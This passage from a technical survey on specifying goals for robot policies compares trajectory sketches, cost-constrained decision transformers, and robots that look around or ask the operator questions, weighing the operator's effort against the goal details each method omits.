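Whether something changes during an attempt is also only a proxy for whether it matters to the operator. The goal still includes the mug's exact place on the shelf and the place of a spoon that the arm nudged by accident, because both change. A vase that never moved in training is part of the context, so $z_t$ may be unable to represent the damage if the arm later breaks it.

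### Showing the path as well as the end

Unlike these methods, the trajectory sketches of Gu and colleagues constrain how the robot reaches the final scene. Their program projects the gripper's recorded positions into the camera image and draws them as a curve. The colour along the curve indicates the time and, in one version, the gripper's height. Circles mark where the gripper closed on an object and where it let go. These drawings serve as hindsight labels for about 73,000 recordings. At run time, the operator draws a curve on the robot's current camera image.

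The researchers tested seven kinds of task that weren't in the recordings, such as folding a towel and picking up an object from a chair.

| Target | Success on unseen kinds of task |
|---|---|
| Sketch with height | 67% |
| Sketch without height | 50% |
| Goal image | 26% |
| Written instruction (RT-1) | 17% |
| Written instruction (RT-2) | 11% |

All the policies learned from the same robot recordings, and RT-2 also learned from internet data. The test favoured sketches because many tasks needed a new combination of familiar motions. A sketch specifies the motion directly, so the operator did part of the planning.

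In the mug task, the operator could draw a curve that keeps clear of the bowl and put the release circle on the shelf. Without height information, that circle would also match a release in front of the shelf. Adding height can distinguish the two releases, depending on the camera angle. If the camera points down at 30 degrees, a gripper that is 5 cm nearer and appears at the same point in the image must be $5 \tan 30° \approx 2.9$ cm higher. If the camera points straight ahead at the shelf, the heights are the same, so adding height doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

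A sketch gives little information about the objects, such as whether the mug should end upright. It also fills in the missing route by requiring a particular one, though the operator would probably accept many others around the bowl. Gu and colleagues keep the curve rough so that the policy can adapt it to what the camera shows.

A full video of the process shows much more than its last frame, including the sugar that someone spilled and swept out of view. But it also adds irrelevant detail, since thirty seconds at ten frames per second gives 300 images, each with its own lighting and arm posture. Gu and colleagues note that long videos are also hard for a network to process and learn from. They tried extracting the path of a person's hand from a video and turning it into a sketch, which keeps the motion and drops the rest. Another compromise is to provide a picture every few seconds, as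 π0.7 does with its subgoal images.

### A return and a cost limit

For target returns, the simplest addition is another number. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem of maximising the average return while keeping the average cost below a limit $k$:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le k,$$

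where $C(\tau)$ is now the total cost of a trajectory. Their policy receives a target return and a cost limit, so the operator can tighten or relax the limit without retraining it.

In the version of the delivery task whose reward ignores collisions, 30 of the 40 recordings with a return of 8 include a collision. If the target also specifies the number of collisions, a return of 8 with 0 collisions matches only the other ten recordings, and a perfectly fitted policy copies those ten.

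If the robot avoided collisions in the ten runs by steering around the chair, the policy will do so too. If the robot always drove straight and the chair happened to be out of the way one time in four, the ten runs were lucky, and the policy will still collide in 75% of its attempts. The paper sets this problem aside by assuming that a policy can reliably reproduce every recorded trajectory. Averaging the costs of similar runs, as ESPER does with returns, might help.

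The two numbers can also conflict. Suppose the fastest run cuts the corner, hits the chair and returns 8.5, while the best clean run returns 8. An operator who asks for 8.5 without collisions is requesting a combination that no recording contains, and the network may miss either target. This may be one reason why, according to the paper, simply adding a cost input to a Decision Transformer "can hardly ensure safety in practice". The full method makes further changes to training, including a policy that samples actions from a distribution instead of predicting a single action. This method earned more reward and stayed within its limits better than the methods it was compared with.

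Conflicts like this one also make some datasets harder than others. The researchers measure difficulty as the best return with a cost at or below the limit minus the best return with a cost at or above it. In the delivery example with a limit of 0, this gives $8 - 8.5 = -0.5$, so the highest return lies outside the limit. When the difference was large and positive, ordinary offline methods stayed within the limit just by pursuing a high return.

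Three years later, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still needed more than plain conditioning. Its method gives more weight to recordings with a good balance of return and cost, and adds a penalty for cost to the training objective. The operator can still change the cost limit after training.

A limit on average cost still allows rare disasters. One run in a hundred with ten collisions has the same average cost as one run in ten with a single collision. The policy can also distinguish runs only by their recorded costs. If nobody recorded broken vases, breaking one adds nothing to a run's cost, so the run can still meet a limit of 0.

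### Asking the operator

The operator can wait for the robot to ask questions instead of describing everything in advance. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible readings of a target, so choosing among 1,024 equally likely readings of the mug photograph would take ten questions. But the robot only needs to ask about differences between the photograph and the current view that it could change. If only the bowl and the daylight differ, one question about the bowl is enough, because the robot can't change the daylight.

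In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) built a system that can look for missing information as well as ask the user for it. A vision-language model receives a written request and the view from a camera on the robot's wrist, then chooses whether to move the camera for another look, ask the user a question or settle on an object. Moving the camera can reveal the label on a box, but the robot has to ask the user which medicine she wants.

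The researchers compared four methods in nine scenes, with one trial of each method per scene. Two of the methods could ask questions but not move the camera before choosing.

| Method | Correct object | Questions | Extra views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look or ask | 9 of 9 | 3 | about 30 |
| Ask about one candidate at a time | 7 of 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Ask about differences between candidates | 7 of 9 | 8 | 0 |
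| Choose from the first view | 2 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

Looking around reduced the number of questions from about one per task to one every three tasks. It also revealed two medicine boxes outside the first view, which questions about the visible boxes could not have done. But finding the volume number on a book took 16 extra views, while the methods that asked the user needed only one question. One of the system's three questions was wasted because the user could only repeat the name of a box that the camera hadn't yet captured.

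Nine scenes are too few for a reliable success rate, and the trials tested which object the robot chose, not what it did with the object. The scenes were also ambiguous by design, whereas in ordinary use a robot has to notice the ambiguity first and then decide whether a question is worth the interruption. If a failure takes up five minutes of the operator's time and a question takes ten seconds, asking saves time on average when the chance of failure is above $10/300$, or about 3%. The mug photograph, with its 20% chance of a mug in mid-air, is well above this threshold. A 1 in 500 chance of breaking a vase is below it, so asking is worthwhile only if breaking the vase is much worse than losing five minutes.

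### Effort and omissions compared

The table compares what each remedy asks of the operator and what it can still get wrong.

| Remedy | Operator's effort | Excess demands | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several photographs, or a distribution fitted to them | photographs from separate occasions | removes those that vary | may drop things that should stay as they were |
| Instruction with a goal image | one sentence | can remove some | separates lookalikes that the sentence mentions |
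| Language-guided mask | one sentence, perhaps a check of the object list | removes most | may hide obstacles |
| Separate context | one goal image | removes fixed scenery | may miss damage to things that never changed in training |
| Drawn path | a drawing for each new scene | adds a particular route | restricts the motion, but not the state of the objects |
| Cost limit | one number | adds none if the limit is achievable | excludes recorded costs only |
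| Questions | an answer every few tasks | can remove those the robot asks about | fills gaps that the robot notices |

Adding information also requires work before the operator enters it. An operator can type a cost limit in a second, but engineers must first record the costs of every trajectory in the data. Myers and colleagues needed instructions for 7,000 recordings before one sentence from an operator was enough.

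Remedies that delete detail are the most likely to replace an excess demand with an omission. A robot that tries to match an irrelevant detail usually fails visibly, by retrying or moving the wrong thing, but one that can no longer see the bowl may break it while putting the mug exactly where the operator wanted. Keeping the full camera image next to a mask reduces this risk without extra work for the operator. Comparing the goal with the first frame also helps, because without that comparison a target cannot specify that the bowl should stay where it is.
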